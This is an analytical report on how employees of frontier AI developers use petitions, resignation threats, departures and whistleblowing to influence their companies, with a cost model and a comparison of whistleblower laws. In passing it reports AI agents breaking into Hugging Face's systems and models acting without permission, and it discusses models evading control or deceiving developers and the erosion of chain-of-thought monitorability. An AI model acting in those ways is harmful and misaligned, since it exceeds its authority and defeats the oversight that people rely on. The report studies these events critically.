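| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Refuse classified work | About 0.3% of Alphabet | The day news of the deal broke | Google signed anyway | The decision was probably already made |
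| OpenAI staff pressure, 2026 | Support regulation; stop funding a pro-AI political group | Unknown | Before the company had committed itself | Backing for two bills; $25 million donation dropped | Public hostility; a wish to shape the rules |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | End military use; a right to refuse projects | Unknown share of 1,000 to 1,200 people | After signing | No ballot yet | None yet |

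Each company in the table gave up little. Google gave up a small contract, Microsoft part of its business with one customer, and OpenAI a donation and some opposition to regulation. The stakes were higher in the 2026 Pentagon deal because the government had shown what it might do to a developer that refused. Even a protest by 5% of Alphabet's staff might not have changed Google's decision, but this is untested because no developer has yet faced a protest that large over a contract with such high stakes.

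Timing probably matters too. The successful campaigns at Google and OpenAI came before the company had committed to a renewal, a payment or a position on a bill. Microsoft is a partial exception, since it withdrew services in the middle of a contract, though after new evidence appeared. But employees often cannot choose when to act, because executives negotiate in private. Turner learned of the talks about two months before the signing, from press reports that Google was close to a deal, while his own managers were telling him that Google would never accept the Pentagon's terms.

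The table also leaves out persuasion that worked without a public fight. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract in 2026 after an internal ethics review. Turner accepts this as a sign that Google's reviews can sometimes block a project. Employees who privately persuade a reviewer or manager leave no petition to count. Public cases may therefore make persuasion look weaker than it is, especially over projects that the company has not yet promised to anyone.

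## Resigning and threatening to resign

Executives can easily ignore a petition as long as everyone who signed it keeps coming to work, but if some of them might leave, executives have to weigh losing them against whatever the company wanted to do.

### A simple model of the threat

Suppose a group of researchers say they will resign unless their employer drops a decision. The company does better to yield when p × C > V, where:

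- p is the probability that the researchers leave because the company goes ahead. People who would leave anyway don't count, since yielding wouldn't keep them.
- C is the cost of losing them. It includes hiring and training successors, delays to the next model, knowledge that nobody wrote down, and the help a rival gets by hiring them. It falls if AI can do more of their work.
- V is what the company gives up by yielding. This can be much more than lost revenue, because an angry customer may retaliate and other staff may make demands of their own.

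Executives have to guess all three. If they think a threat is a bluff, their estimate of p will be low, no matter how sincere the researchers are.

The figures below are purely illustrative and concern a contract worth $300 million to the company.

| Who threatens to leave | p | C | p × C | Does the company yield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One research engineer | 50% | $10 million | $5 million | No |
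| 20 engineers from different teams | 50% | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| 20 engineers who together run the main product | 50% | $800 million | $400 million | Yes |
| The chief scientist | 20% | $2 billion | $400 million | Yes |

One departure is rarely enough because the company weighs the whole value of the contract against losing one person, whose colleagues can usually cover for a while. Losing 20 engineers from one team hurts the company far more than losing 20 from different teams, because it leaves nobody who knows how that team's system works. Losing a chief scientist may be so damaging that even an unlikely departure is worth preventing, which is why Turner put his hopes in Jeff Dean.

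Engineers from different teams could still get the contract dropped if enough of them signed. If the company expected to lose $5 million for each engineer who signed, it would take 61. One of them might be willing to pay $500,000 to see the contract dropped, but would forfeit $4 million in unvested shares by leaving. This engineer's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 60 others sign. If the chance of that is 5%, signing brings an expected benefit of $25,000. If there is also a 30% chance that too few people sign, and a 50% chance that the engineer would then resign, the expected loss from signing is 30% × 50% × $4 million, or $600,000.

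So the engineer waits to see who else signs. If everyone reasons this way, nobody signs, even though 61 signatures would make the company drop the contract and nobody would have to leave. Organisers can reduce the risk by collecting secret pledges that take effect only once there are 61. It also helps if another employer offers to replace the lost shares.

A resignation that has already happened gives the company no such reason to yield, because the company has lost the person whatever it does next. The resignation can still have an indirect effect if it leads executives to expect more departures or prompts customers, journalists or legislators to act.

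### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's employees took only days to organise a joint threat to resign, rather than waiting for one another to act. On Friday 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman resigned the same day. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire both men to lead a new research unit, and OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter demanding that the directors reinstate the two men and then resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

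More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, left the board.

In the model's terms, C was nearly the whole value of the company, which investors were about to put at $86 billion. Even if the directors saw only a one-in-ten chance that the staff would leave, the expected loss was about $8.6 billion. The threat was also unusually safe for employees to make, because Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that Microsoft would match their pay, and senior executives signed too, which gave other employees little reason to fear punishment.

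The three directors who had not changed sides held no shares in the company, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission. According to the staff's letter, these directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. A board that believes this will not yield merely because the company might lose $86 billion. The staff's plan to move to Microsoft was harder to dismiss, because they would have kept building the same technology there, outside the non-profit's control.

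#### The share sale

At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a deal that would let employees sell roughly $1 billion of their shares. That averages about $1.3 million per employee, though longer-serving staff had more to sell. The price valued OpenAI at nearly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, but it went ahead after he came back.

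Researchers who protest normally put their shares at risk, but because of the share sale, these employees risked losing a large payment if they did nothing. They could sell if the threat worked, and they had Microsoft's job offer if it failed. However, Business Insider later reported that few of them wanted to work at Microsoft, and that one employee called the letter a bluff that had worked.

Money wasn't the only motive. OpenAI had grown quickly, so the signatories must have included many recent hires with little or nothing to sell. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. Business Insider reported that some felt pressured by colleagues to sign. The sale probably motivated long-serving staff most, and others followed their lead.

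#### Whose interests the threat served

The letter served the interests of Altman, the investors, Microsoft and most employees. It also led to the removal of most of the directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of those interests. The directors may have been wrong to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision.

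The episode shows that a developer cannot survive losing nearly all its staff. People sometimes also cite it as proof that AI researchers can make their employer do what they want, but the employees who signed the letter were defending their chief executive and the value of their own shares. Staff who want to cancel a profitable contract or delay a model are asking colleagues to accept a lower share price, and their executives will probably oppose them. It would be much harder to get 90% of a company to sign a letter making those demands.

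### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

None of the researchers who resigned in autumn 2026 had hundreds of colleagues threatening to follow. Coxon left Anthropic in early September after three years of working on how to train models, first at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares.

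An Anthropic researcher announced his resignation in a post that said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they must reach superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) before someone less responsible did.

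A little-known engineer with four months' service was probably easy for Anthropic to replace, but more than 100 million people viewed the post within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares that with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's farewell to OpenAI in 2024 and roughly a million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Sharma had also warned of great danger, but then said he would move back to Britain and become "invisible" for a time, PC Gamer reported.

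Coxon stayed in public view, and Anthropic researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Joe Benton, who had left about two weeks earlier, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

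This support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer, but it doesn't fully explain his reach. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, since most Americans had turned against new data centres during the year and were ready to distrust AI companies. He also suggests that people may have believed the warning partly because they kept seeing it. Repetition can make a false claim believable as easily as a true one, so the number of views isn't evidence either way about whether Coxon is right.

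Coxon had less evidence than the size of his audience might suggest. Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders disregarding a warning, and no proposal for what should change. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

#### What followed

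Politicians reacted within two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A week after the post, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

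Amodei, Altman and Musk all said within days that AI development needed to slow down. But other tech leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. It's also unclear how much Coxon influenced the three executives' statements. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given similar warnings days before Coxon's post. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, think the executives' statements added to the surge of public attention.

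On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, where Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, were also due to speak. He said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to each put a number on the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know, and that a 1% risk would be as unacceptable as a 20% one. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

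The council was considering several bills, including one to require outside approval of AI systems used in the city. But a city has limited power over companies that operate worldwide, and Izaguirre describes Congress as inactive. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and had signed an agreement with the companies that contained only voluntary steps.

Coxon's departure had no obvious effect on what Anthropic built, and the company released the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 two months later. Before he left, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without permission. Nolan attributes those pauses partly to growing concern among researchers, more than 1,300 of whom had signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow automated AI development. If that is right, researchers who stayed in their jobs affected training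 more than the year's most famous resignation did. OpenAI nevertheless began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

Robinson knew far more than Coxon about how his employer made decisions. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced that he had quit and called the company's culture "broken".

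Robinson's criticism is also more specific. He objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying it "guarantees periodic failures", which he says get bigger as the models become more capable. One of his examples was an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he wants developers to work more like nuclear power stations.

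Engineers know much better how a reactor can fail than how a new model can, which weakens the comparison. Developers use trial and error partly because they lack that knowledge. But Robinson's argument doesn't depend on predicting each failure. If nobody can say what a more capable model will do, releasing it to find out becomes more dangerous with each generation.

OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson had not threatened to resign unless the company changed course, and his essay blamed culture, which executives can promise to improve without doing anything outsiders can check. OpenAI also lost the person who wrote its reports when he resigned, though it can hire another author.

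### Departures from Google over military work

Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind for different reasons. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that would route electricity more efficiently through power grids. Her doubts began when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and grew with the Pentagon deal. In her October resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human", Biddle reports. She no longer believed that the technology would do more good than harm, even if it made power grids more efficient.

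Google kept both contracts but retreated on DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism after Liguori revealed it. Of the three autumn resignations, hers led to the clearest change by an employer, though not on the issue that made her leave. Her disclosure put more pressure on Google than her departure did, because the clause was hard to defend once it was public, while one research engineer was easy to replace.

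Turner also resigned over the Pentagon deal, in June, but Google had already signed it. The dozen or so employees who resigned over Project Maven in 2018 left while Google was still deciding whether to renew the contract, and thousands of their colleagues had signed the letter against it. Executives had reason to expect more resignations if they renewed, so these departures probably worried them more than isolated ones would have, although the effect of the resignations can't be separated from that of the letter.

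### Yoshua Bengio's case for leaving

Bengio wants many more people to leave frontier AI companies. His essay of 8 October is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved and assumed that others would solve any problems in time. He thinks people at frontier companies may be deceiving themselves in the same way.

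Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects the usual reasons for staying in the race. Companies say that the United States must build the technology before China does, and each believes that only it would use the technology morally. Bengio replies that no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely. He doesn't expect governments to regulate it in time, even though the companies ask them to.

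Bengio instead offers work on AI that is safe by design at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal for that purpose. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He would benefit from persuading researchers to leave, since he wants to hire some of them. But his offer also answers the practical objection that people who care about safety have nowhere else to work on it. LawZero cannot match a developer's resources, though, since the governments' commitment is only about 0.4% of OpenAI's expected spending on compute in 2026.

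Bengio's advice to leave also gives up bargaining power, because a researcher who has left can no longer threaten to leave. He does not suggest that people first use the threat to demand something. Several hundred researchers who made a joint demand and were ready to resign might win a concession, whereas the company could replace them if they left one at a time over a year. The advice makes most sense for people who think their employer won't concede anything important, or who don't want to take part in the work on any terms.

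#### Would less cautious people take over?

Many researchers stay because they expect someone less careful to take their job. Companies reason the same way about their rivals, which The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes as a trap.

The effect of one person's resignation depends on how different the successor would be. A vacancy on a safety team mostly attracts people who care about safety. Dylan Scandinaro, for example, was a safety researcher at Anthropic until early 2026 and then led OpenAI's Preparedness team. Coxon worked on training models, so his successor will probably do similar work about as well. That weakens the case for staying, but it also means that his leaving did very little to slow the race.

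OpenAI's history suggests a different danger, that nobody will replace a leader who resigns. The company dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders left, and The Next Web reports that it did the same to the AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. This gives careful people who want to protect such a team some reason to stay. But leaders can also leave because their team is already in decline. The Superalignment team was already short of the compute it had been promised, so staying might have kept the team in existence without giving it any more influence.

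#### Would outsiders lose a source of information?

Former employees who speak out need people still inside the company who can say whether they're right. Kokotajlo told a Senate panel on 30 September that he had quit OpenAI partly to speak more freely, but by then he had been away from its unreleased models for more than two years. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) draws on a recent public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher. Coxon's warning likewise carried more weight because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it.

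Inside knowledge helps the public only if insiders can share it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers published, and that this had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of advanced AI. Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, publicly contradicted any reassuring account of their company while still working there. The case for staying to keep outsiders informed is therefore much stronger at a developer that tolerates such statements than at one that punishes them.

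Benton compromised by leaving Anthropic for METR, giving up his place inside a developer to join an organisation that sometimes gets to examine one. In August, for instance, METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Benton thinks companies should have to report dangerous incidents and submit to independent assessment. If they did, a careful researcher would have less reason to stay at a company just to monitor it.

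#### Could a few careful people matter in a crisis?

This is the hardest reply to test. Someone who stays for years without changing anything may one day notice that a model is deceiving its developers, or refuse to approve a release that would end in disaster, and that could justify all the years of waiting. The public may never hear about such successes, so the known cases probably leave some of them out.

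OpenAI's decision to slow a model in August 2026 is some evidence that it helps to have careful researchers inside the company. Someone had to test the model's hacking ability and report that it had reached a critical level, and careful testers are more likely to find such a result and insist that it be taken seriously. The Hugging Face attack points the other way, because it happened while OpenAI employed many safety researchers. One of them, Robinson, left believing that the company's whole approach made such failures inevitable.

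In November 2023, four OpenAI directors used their formal power to remove the chief executive and lost to the rest of the company within five days. A few careful researchers don't have that power, so they are even less likely to prevail by numbers alone. They are most useful in a crisis if their jobs give them early warning and some authority, and if they have already decided what would make them refuse. A researcher who runs the tests that determine whether a model is released has a much better reason to stay than one whose work mainly makes the next model more capable. Bengio's argument is hard for the second researcher to answer.

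### Moving to a rival

Many researchers who leave a frontier developer join another. Coxon had gone from OpenAI to Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI safety staff. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024, and so did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Schulman left within months for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, joined the same company.

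A threat to resign is stronger when the researcher could join a rival company. The rival can replace the shares the researcher would forfeit by leaving, so executives have more reason to believe the threat. They also have more to lose, because a competitor would gain the researcher's skills. An employer might make a concession to someone with an offer from a rival that it would refuse to someone planning to retire.

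But the industry as a whole loses nothing. If a departure delays OpenAI by three months and speeds Anthropic up by three months, frontier models arrive at about the same time, but from a different company. The move may even speed up development, since a company close behind the leader has more reason to hurry than one far behind, and a start-up such as Thinking Machines adds another competitor. The Pentagon could also buy from the researcher's new employer if the old one withdrew.

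Researchers who change companies could still improve the industry if enough of them chose the most careful developer. That developer could then build better models without lowering its standards, and rivals might raise theirs to keep their staff. Anthropic's founders had hoped for something like this, and the company kept its two red lines when the Pentagon threatened it, but it also dropped its promise to pause. Coxon had tried both companies, and by his account the people at Anthropic understood the danger better but were still racing.

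## Whistleblowing and its legal protection

Jacob Coxon warned the public in general terms when he left Anthropic. A whistleblower usually discloses something more specific, such as a test result or an accident the company has kept secret. The law may then forbid the employer to retaliate, depending largely on what the person disclosed and to whom.

Most American frontier developers are based in California. Their staff rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers every industry, and on SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

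### From evidence to the press

A researcher who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon can describe the result from memory, but an investigator will want the test logs. Copying them is risky, because the developer can treat this as a breach of confidentiality whatever the researcher does with the copies. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who pass trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving trade secrets to a journalist, or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

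The next step is usually to tell someone inside the company. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief the board on reports every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only a few people are allowed to use the channel, the company could identify the one who made a report fairly easily.

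Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 bans retaliation against them only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the report revealed a violation or a serious danger. An employee who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if the company identified and fired them.

Employees can report directly to California's attorney general or a federal authority without first reporting internally, although "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Both may do little with the report, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic risks from AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law also doesn't require the attorney general or federal authorities to keep the employee's identity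 confidential.

California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It also does not protect disclosures to private safety organisations, an omission that became important when OpenAI fired three researchers in October.

### When the danger is lawful

Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws with offences such as fraud or illegal dumping in mind, where an employee can point to a rule and to evidence that the company broke it. Much of what worries frontier researchers is legal. No American law forbids a company from training a model that might escape its control, and California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of legal violations. Before 2026, a researcher who reported this kind of concern to the attorney general had no protection under that law.

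SB 53 protects some reports of lawful dangers, but only from "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition. The risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

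- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An attack that shuts down hospital computers can meet the definition if a model carries it out without human oversight, but not if a criminal directs the model, however many people die. A researcher who wants to warn about an unsupervised attack beforehand has to judge whether it would harm more than 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI expects this threshold to discourage reports, because the risks are new and hard to quantify, and it knows of no precedent for such a threshold.

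It is also uncertain who counts as a covered employee. A security engineer who protects model weights might qualify, or a court might limit the term to the safety team. Contractors generally don't qualify, although developers often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. San Francisco Public Press reports in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that early drafts were broader and that legislators cut the law's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that, under the law, employees' moral responsibility to describe the risks is far greater than companies' legal responsibility to do so.

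SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a company that breaks its own published promises now breaks the law. Any employee, covered or not, can report such a violation, a materially false statement about risk, or a failure to report a critical incident to the state within 15 days. This route may prove more useful than the rule on catastrophic risks, because the employee only has to compare what the company did with what it wrote.

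A developer can weaken this protection by promising less. While its framework includes a pledge to pause training, like the one Anthropic dropped from its scaling policy in February, staff can report a breach of that pledge. Once the developer removes it, they can report only a failure to publish a justification for the change.

California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a company spending billions on compute. A lawsuit is a bigger threat. Under the state's *SB 53*, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees.

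### Classified work

Staff who work on classified systems have fewer options. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's whistleblower rules do not override the protection of classified information. In Britain, a disclosure is not protected if making it is an offence, as it may be under the Official Secrets Acts.

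A separate American law protects defence contractors' employees who report lawbreaking or gross mismanagement connected with a Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to the Pentagon's inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager at their own company. This law covers more kinds of danger than SB 53 and sets no minimum number of deaths. But it excludes much of the work that contractors do for intelligence agencies, which have their own procedures. It's also unclear whether a danger to civilians in another country counts as a danger to the public.

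These protections do not allow an employee to show classified material to someone without clearance. Suppose a cleared engineer saw a model repeatedly recommend targets from outdated records, as Maven may have done before the Minab school strike. The engineer could tell the inspector general, but would then depend on officials in the same government that chose to use the system. Giving the records to METR or a newspaper could lead to prosecution, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence to charges of leaking national security secrets.

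### How the laws compare

California's rules are narrower than Europe's and those in a bill now before Congress. New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, contains no whistleblower protection, so the table lists the state's general whistleblower law instead.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and general labour law | Employees; only "covered employees" for lawful dangers | Violations of law; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders, lawyers' fees; state fine of up to $10,000 |
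| EU: Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders; also relatives at risk of retaliation through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer must justify its action |
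| UK: Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, likely danger to health or safety, concealment of these | The employer, listed regulators; the press under stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation; interim relief |
| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors | AI-related violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could allow theft of AI | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
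| New York: general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

The EU's protection covers reports of breaches of law, and the AI Act makes more conduct a breach. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce what the act calls systemic risks, so a researcher in Paris may be able to report as a violation something that would not be one in San Francisco. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted tool for such reports. The protection also covers people who go public if the authorities take no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if there is reason to believe the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. An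 American employee can report to the AI Office, but a European court would struggle to reverse a dismissal in California.

British law protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is lawful. But the danger must be "likely", which an appeal tribunal, in a case about legal duties, interpreted as more probable than not. On that reading, a Google DeepMind researcher who believed a model had a 5% chance of causing mass deaths might not be protected for saying so. Britain also has no general AI regulator to receive the report. If a disclosure does meet the legal conditions, a non-disparagement clause cannot prevent it, because the law overrides the contract.

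The American bill would fill the largest gap in federal law, because it covers dangers that break no law and sets no threshold of deaths or damage. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups have backed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee that handles it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), updated in June, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Even if Congress passes the bill, it will not protect someone who talks to the press or a private safety group.

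New York's general whistleblower law may make up for much of what the RAISE Act lacks. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers will have a legal duty to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, so an employee in New York who reveals a breach will be reporting a violation of law. The general law also covers reports of a serious danger to even one person.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

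In June 2024, less than three weeks after the press revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

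They asked developers to commit not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked developers to commit to supporting a culture of open criticism and to not retaliating against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

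The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. Developers hold information that could help a rival or a hostile government, and they cannot protect it if each employee decides when the proper process has failed. But if staff can never raise concerns outside the company, managers can ignore internal complaints indefinitely. The signatories tried to limit the risk by accepting that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists.

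#### What developers have published since

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting officials. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. The policy offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

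In its scaling policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code's signs of a healthy attitude to risk include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who informs the authorities about systemic risks.

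These commitments partly meet the letter's first two requests. None includes a promise to tolerate the public disclosure of confidential information as a last resort, or makes clear when an employee may consult an independent safety organisation. OpenAI's staff did consult such organisations regularly in 2026, sometimes at the company's request.

### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three researchers say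 Wang also coined the term "pacing", which was popularized by the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

OpenAI's investigation reportedly began after an article in The Information on 1 September said that the company's new Astra model used a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal, says that the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. It reportedly found that they had used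 disappearing messages.

#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it has not said publicly what the violations were.

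#### What the researchers say

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, dated a week after the firings. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. They deny that they were the source for The Information and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, since the article undermined their own attempt to get several companies to agree on limits on models that people cannot monitor.

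Each of them describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. Her inbox mixed the two accounts together, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.
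- Balesni says he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. By his account, he was working with other companies on preserving monitorability, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them. They ask the company to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also want written rules on how staff may work with outsiders, and they worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has not abandoned its commitment to safety.

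#### What remains unknown

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the three researchers shared, or whether a written rule clearly forbade it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That would be a legitimate secret, and OpenAI would have good reason to investigate a suspected leak of it. The disappearing messages are inconclusive. They could hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely, and they also erase messages that might have cleared the researchers.

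Oddly, one investigation produced three different explanations. An inquiry into one leak can easily turn up unrelated breaches, and OpenAI may have judged each one serious. An inquiry can also give managers a pretext to remove inconvenient people. OpenAI could help outsiders decide between these two possibilities by publishing the rules it says the researchers broke, even if it kept the messages private.

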